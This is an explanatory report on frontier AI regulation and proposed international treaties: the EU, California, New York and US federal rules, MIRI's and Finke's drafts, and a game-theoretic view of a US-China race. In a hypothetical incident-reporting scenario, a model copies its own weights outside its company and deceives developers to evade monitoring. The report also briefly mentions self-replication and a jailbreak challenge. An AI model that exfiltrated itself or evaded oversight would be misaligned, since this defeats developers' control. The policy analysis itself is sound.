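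New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act now identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing costs, with the same $500 million threshold as California's. These companies must publish a safety framework, but the act no longer bans them from releasing unreasonably risky models.

New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. The state is also setting up a specialised regulator, an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement of their main owners with the office and share its running costs. The office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting instead of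 the state's own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Other states may follow. A frontier safety bill passed in Illinois in the spring of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The federal government's voluntary framework

The main federal measure is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with hacking. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

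The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the company choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval process for new models.

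The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The government still had not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the framework covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download.

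The US government can also compel AI companies to act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, as Scribner reported. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, rather than an AI safety law.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made further promises at the end of September by signing the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

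### Attempts to override state laws

In the United States, a federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Technology companies and the Trump administration have argued that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, according to Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study*. The Senate rejected it in July by 99 votes to 1.

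Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law is not about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both remain law.

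The main proposals in Congress now combine pre-emption with some federal safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

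AI companies disagree about how a federal law should affect state laws. Gao reports that OpenAI wants the large states to pass similar laws first, so that Congress can adopt them as a national standard. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and be able to block dangerous models. It opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

### The bills in Congress, including a ban on superintelligence

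Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three proposals show how widely members disagree on catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it went to committee the same day. It would require companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, but not smaller firms, to be transparent and undergo independent assessments. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters presented the bill as a uniform alternative to separate state rules.

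A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would go further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

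The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban extends to systems with what the bill calls precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Depending on how strictly the department interpreted these terms, the ban could cover models that companies already sell.

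People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants the United States and China to agree on limits, called for "a more measured approach".

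Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. At the United Nations in September, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

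### One model under each set of rules

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments are converging on the broad outline of frontier regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope. To illustrate the differences, suppose that an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion begins planning a new model in January 2027. The company has signed the EU code and will offer the model in Europe, California and New York. The main training run will use 10^26 FLOP.

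That is ten times the European threshold. California's law applies only above 10^26, so it would not cover a model that used exactly that amount. However, fine-tuning counts towards the total and will take the model over that threshold. New York uses the same test. The company's main obligations would then be as follows.

| Stage | European Union | California | New York | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
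| Before or during training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Finish a safety framework within four weeks of that notice and send it to the AI Office within five working days | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and file an ownership statement with the Department of Financial Services | Nothing required. May ask whether the model is "covered" |
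| By release | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Have technical documentation ready and publish a summary of the training data | Publish a transparency report with a summary of the risk assessments | Publish a similar report | Nothing required. May offer up to 30 days of early access |
| After a serious incident | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | No AI-specific duty |
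| Regularly | Review the framework every year and update the model report | Review the framework every year. Send summaries of internal-use risk every three months | Similar reviews and summaries. Renew the ownership statement every two years | Nothing required |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $300 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

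The EU framework must also be ready at least two weeks before release. If the full model report is late, the company can send a shorter version first and take up to 15 more working days to send the rest. The company would probably write one framework and adapt it for all three governments, since they require much of the same information.

The incident rules differ in what companies must report as well as how quickly. Suppose that after its release the model copies its own weights to a server outside the company, without injuring anyone. Under the EU code this is a serious security breach, and the company must report it to the AI Office within five days. In California the loss of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The company would still have to report the incident within 15 days if the model had deceived its developers to get past their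 monitoring and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's definitions mostly follow California's, but its deadline is 72 hours.

If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have to do more than report. It would have to stop work until the new department had written its rules, and then submit its plans for approval. If the department decided that the model matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, the company could not release it, and the department would supervise the model's destruction.

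## The argument for an international agreement to limit AI

Even the Sanders-Casar bill would bind only people and companies subject to American law. If a laboratory in another country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, Americans would be in as much danger as everyone else. Supporters of a treaty conclude that nobody is safe unless every government able to host such a laboratory accepts limits.

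They also think that a country that stopped alone would achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Six months of extra safety research would be better than none, but the United States would give up its lead to get it, and the danger would then come from another country.

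A halt also has to come before a model capable of catastrophic harm exists. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find, but running the finished model takes far fewer, and anyone with a copy of its weights can do it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train the next one. A model that could do AI research would be even harder to contain, because it might discover training methods that need less computing power and so make a limit on hardware ineffective.

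Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously have such abilities. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, limiting training may soon no longer be enough, and a treaty would need more intrusive controls than its supporters have designed.

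Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough for a halt. Other dangerous industries work to much stricter standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). The comparison supports a halt only if the 10% estimate is roughly right. The argument is also stronger for loss of control than for misuse, since a limit on training new models would not stop a criminal from using an old one to design a virus.

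### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty of November 2025 is the most detailed so far. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and precedents from arms control. They offer it as an illustration and expect that governments would divide its contents among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons.

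Under Article I, members promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how close it is safe to get, they must also stop work that brings superintelligence materially nearer. They must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council can act only when both agree. A technical body handles daily operations, including inspecting sites, keeping registers and proposing changes to the rules, and either government can veto the body's decisions. Other countries may join the treaty and sometimes take part in the council's debates, but they have no vote unless the council expands. The council can amend the treaty without their consent (Article XIV).

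Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and a council of two can decide faster than an assembly of 190. But countries such as France or India would have to place their AI industries under the joint control of two foreign governments, which is a lot to ask. The draft leaves room for more council members, and Scher and colleagues accept that the other large powers will join only if it suits their interests.

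Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would be hard to include in an agreement because China would not accept it as a fellow member state. The draft's solution is based on nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, into its facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

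### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV sets the limits on training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body makes an exception for a safe use such as medicine or self-driving cars |
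| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The main limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it. People could keep using those models, partly because many of their developers have published the weights, which nobody can recall. The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models.

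To enforce the limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its owner would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each government would have to find and register every such cluster in its country within 120 days, then update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

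The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore carry out small experiments but would struggle to break the main prohibition. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, and Article VII requires continuous checks on how the registered chips are used, which is a separate technical problem.

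Limiting computing power is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years from now, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22, and the owner of an unregistered cluster could train it in a week.

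Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Members may not fund, host, publish or teach research that the technical body has prohibited. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is still allowed as long as it does not make AI more capable in general.

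The closest precedent for a ban on AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the federal government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Such a ban would raise the same question for many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Under Article IX, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations.

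The ban on research is the weakest part of the draft agreement, and the training limits depend on it. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. But most researchers would probably obey the law, and a discovery that can't be published, funded or discussed would spread slowly. The ban could slow progress considerably without stopping it.

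### Violations, non-members and withdrawal

If American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China, the United States would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation was unconvincing, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But China sits on the council, which decides by consensus, so it could block the inspection, as the United States could if the roles were reversed.

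The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule. A challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The AI treaty's council would also need consensus to formally find that a member had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers and giving both governments all the information that the technical body collects. That would help the United States discover a violation but would not help the council respond.

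Article XII, on "Protective Actions", lets a member act without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must explain it publicly and stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate.

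The same article applies to countries that never joined and, unlike members, never agreed to the rule. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter grants that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. They point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments will use force against a technology they fear, but not that doing so is legal. Iran, the target in each case, also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

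Members also could not normally sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Selling them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, would need authorisation. A country that joined could keep its AI chips and buy more. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, whose members receive civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections.

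A member may withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its registered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It may still be subject to protective actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could find in earlier treaties. They were thinking of North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite sanctions.

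### What its authors think could go wrong

Scher and colleagues believe that their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. They expect it to become less effective with every year of AI progress. They call their numbers guesses. They write that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft sets its limit at 16 chips.

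They also worry that the draft may be too permissive. It leaves the chips intact, so a government that decided to break the treaty could begin a large training run quickly, and others would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend that time to a decade or more. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think that inspections and a credible threat of force would be enough.

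Critics might call the draft too harsh because a government that tracks researchers and inspects data centres could use those powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the alternative is worse, because a group of ten people or fewer might control the first superintelligence. This reply rests on the assumptions that superintelligence is coming and that someone could control it, so a reader who doubts either has less reason to accept the surveillance.

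The largest obstacle is that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore describe a path that starts with much smaller steps. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and share information about risks, then set up secure lines of communication and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The early steps would be useful even if no treaty followed.

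### How an agreement should end

The draft has no expiry date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the limits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, but leave the details to others. Most arms control treaties have the same gap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly deal with a member that wants to leave before that point.

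The omission matters more for AI than for biological weapons, because nobody expects biological weapons to become safe and a ban on them can be permanent. Most supporters of limits on AI want them to last only until developers can build powerful systems safely, and a government may hesitate to sign an agreement if it can't tell when that will be.

Finke looks for a condition for lifting the limits that reflects the real danger, that everyone can verify, that leaves governments some freedom and that has worked before. None of his candidates does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but is unrelated to safety, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose. Good behaviour by today's models would also be weak evidence about stronger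 ones.

A panel of experts could assess the danger more directly, though governments might not accept its judgment. It is also unclear what technical achievement the panel should require. Finke describes one company's attempt to make a model that nobody could trick into giving harmful answers. Testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and none got it to give harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relaxed a treaty's limits because of the first result would have acted too soon.

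Finke recommends postponing the decision on how to relax the limits. They would apply for five years while a new organisation studied the matter and proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members first agreed to study the ozone layer and then adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. The AI treaty would start with limits because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

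The two proposals have opposite outcomes if governments cannot agree. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to lift them, so anyone who wants to resume development has to convince the other side that it is safe. Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless the members agree to keep them, so whoever still sees a danger has to convince the rest. Finke's plan would be easier to sign, but a government that regretted signing would have a reason to obstruct the new organisation and wait for the limits to expire.

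They differ over withdrawal too. Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, such as a country outside the treaty suddenly obtaining enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. MIRI would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender its chips. This would prevent a quick exit, but a government that felt trapped might cheat instead. Finke says he would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

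### Agreements that stop short of a ban

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would let developers keep building larger models unless AI Safety Institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up these public bodies to test AI. Under the treaty, the institutes would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it during training, with access to its internal workings. The treaty would cover military as well as commercial models, and would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

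Scholefield and colleagues leave it unclear what triggers a pause. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but also that governments must act if the institutes determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If nobody understands a model's dangers, work on it would stop under the first rule but continue under the second. The difference matters because present tests cannot certify that a system is safe, as Britain's institute has acknowledged.

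A country's own institute may be the only one with the security clearance to examine its most sensitive models, so the American institute would probably judge American models and the Chinese institute Chinese models. Other institutes would have to trust the results, even though an institute that answers to a government in an AI race has a reason to be lenient. Still, much of this treaty extends work that the institutes already do, and countries would give up far less under it than under MIRI's if AI turned out to be safe.

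Many proposals take the IAEA as their model, including one that OpenAI's leaders made in May 2023. The NPT lets five of its members have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and the IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. An AI agency could similarly inspect data centres and large training runs while leaving ordinary uses alone.

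Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure stable, whereas 10^24 FLOP will train a more capable model next year than this year. The NPT has also failed to stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons outside it. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI's staff argue that it would not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, so an AI treaty could not exempt five countries from its limits as the NPT does.

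Robert Trager and others have proposed an agency that would certify governments instead of inspecting companies. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a country that failed to enforce international standards would lose its certificate, and certified countries would then restrict trade with it in AI products. The proposal relies on the appeal of a large market, whereas MIRI's draft relies on the threat of force. Trade restrictions would work well against a country that wants to export AI but badly against one that wants a weapon.

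Other proposals would create a joint international laboratory and let only that laboratory train the largest models. This would end the race between companies but put all the dangerous work in one place. Finke adds that such a laboratory could become powerful compared with the governments that founded it.

More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It took a different approach, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, but leaving the choice of red lines to them. Possible examples are controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission. The signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the agency that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention is a better precedent for red lines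 than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because it bans the same weapons for every member.

Governments are about to miss the deadline for agreeing red lines on AI. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for them (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI, shared testing methods and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His timetable ends almost a year after the red lines deadline, and he asked for risk management rather than the prohibitions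 sought in the call for red lines.

Red lines are easier to explain to voters than a limit measured in FLOP, and they would not restrict most AI. But many of them apply to what a finished model does. A rule against self-replication is little help to a developer deciding which training run to cancel, and regulators might learn of a violation only after the model had copied itself.

The July letter from AI companies' staff was more modest. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees had signed when it appeared, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed as individuals, and the companies did not sign. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the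 AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026) that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

The companies went further on 12 September, when the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This supports the claim that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since executives who were free to slow down would not need to ask for help. But a company that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until someone can make the others slow down.

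The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it prohibits | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP and research that advances general AI | The United States and China, through a joint council and, in the last resort, any member by force | Never, unless both agree to end it |
| Fixed-term limit (Finke) | Training above an agreed amount of compute | Member governments, mainly through the damage to a violator's reputation | After five years, unless members extend it or agree on conditions for relaxing the limit |
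| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Continued development of a model that safety institutes find unacceptably risky | National governments, on the institutes' findings | No date given |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Large training runs without inspection | Inspectors report violations and governments punish them | Varies. The NPT has been permanent since 1995 |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Whatever uses and behaviour governments put on the list | Left to governments | No date given |
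| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not applicable |

### Who defines superintelligence

A treaty that forbids superintelligence must define it. MIRI's draft defines it as AI with such superhuman abilities that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes the danger accurately, but inspectors could not safely test whether a system meets it. The broader definition in the Sanders-Casar bill is easier to test for but might cover products already on sale.

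The draft avoids the problem by relying on compute. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. Inspectors can then argue about how much compute was used rather than about a prediction. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Other proposals set their first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins. Companies can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

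Finke mentions a more direct alternative: restricting systems by what they can do, such as replicate themselves or carry out advanced cyberattacks. This would avoid needlessly restricting large but harmless models. But no one has yet defined these abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around, so compute is probably the better basis for a first treaty, with tests of ability added as they improve.

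### How the limits would change

Any fixed limit on training compute will become outdated as training methods improve. If they improve threefold each year and the limit stays at 10^24 FLOP, then after two years a developer could lawfully build a model that would originally have taken nine times as much compute. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 10^23 FLOP. The ban on research is meant to slow these improvements, but Scher and colleagues expect some to continue.

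The draft lets the head of the technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. This consensus rule stops either government from raising the limits alone, but it also lets either one block a permanent reduction and allow the limits to become obsolete.

Some other proposals would review the threshold every year or even every couple of months. A safer design might lower the threshold automatically by a set amount each year unless the council agreed to keep it, so that deadlock would make the treaty stricter. Governments would dislike giving up that much control, and the threshold would eventually fall low enough to restrict harmless research unless the treaty set a minimum.

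### What people would lose

Under MIRI's draft, people would keep the AI models they already have, along with self-driving cars, medical tools and most other specialised systems. They would lose the more capable general-purpose models that companies would otherwise build. The loss could be large, because some of the most useful recent work has come from general models. Shantanu Jain, who works at OpenAI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* but wrote in a comment on it that AI was making mathematical breakthroughs and accelerating scientific research.

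The length of the halt matters most. By a rough test based on Charles Jones's figures, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to save lives on balance. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, and a 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by around ten points. By this test, someone who puts the risk at 10% should reject such a halt, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that extinction is almost certain should readily accept it.

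Although this test overstates the harm of delay, a five-year limit on Finke's terms would need to lower the risk by only about two and a half percentage points to pass it. However, Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be long enough to solve the alignment problem.

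## The argument that rivalry rules out a treaty, and what governments have agreed so far

A treaty like MIRI's would need both the United States and China to consent, and its critics doubt that both ever will. Some think a binding limit would be dangerous even if both signed, because it could stop careful developers while reckless ones carried on.

The leading country has the most to lose by stopping. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

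A treaty may also increase the reward for cheating. During a race, a secret project might gain a few months on its rivals. If the rivals have stopped, the same project could give its owner a lead that nobody can close. Governments without a free press or independent courts can hide such a project most easily, so a treaty might in practice restrain only the countries that obey it.

These arguments assume that whoever wins the race can control what it has built. Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If other developers are no better prepared, an American lead would only determine which country lost control first. But a government that accepts this may still race if it expects the other side to.

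### How belief in catastrophe changes the race

The table below gives invented payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| | China limits AI | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits AI** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back on AI, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back.

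Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20. A country that races alone can then expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5.

| | China limits AI | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US limits AI** | 3, 3 | −2, 2.5 |
| **US races** | 2.5, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

The United States is now better off limiting AI if China does too, but it should still race if China races, because holding back alone would not remove the danger. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries prefer the treaty, but each will keep to it only if it trusts the other enough. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 64% chance that China will. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a 21% chance that China will hold back is enough.

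Racing alone stops being worthwhile once the risk passes 8%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that point falls to about 1%.

However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If American leaders put the risk at 10% and Chinese leaders put it at 1%, China would still gain by racing if the United States stopped, so the United States could not safely stop. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign a treaty. This lack of worry may be a bigger obstacle than mistrust, since inspections can reduce mistrust but can't persuade a government that the danger is real.

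### Staying ahead through export controls

Some people who reject a treaty would rather slow China's progress in AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bessent said the best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

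A leader far ahead of its rivals could be safer, because it could pause for safety work without losing its place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, includes some theoretical support for this. In one of those works, Stafford and colleagues model technology races and find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also find that spending on safety can backfire, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

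A country's lead in AI reduces the danger only if that country uses it to be careful. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also promised to watch the technology closely.

The lead may also be too short to be much use. Scher and colleagues put it at around six months in 2025. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. He expects that even with the same level of security, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety research after a breakthrough.

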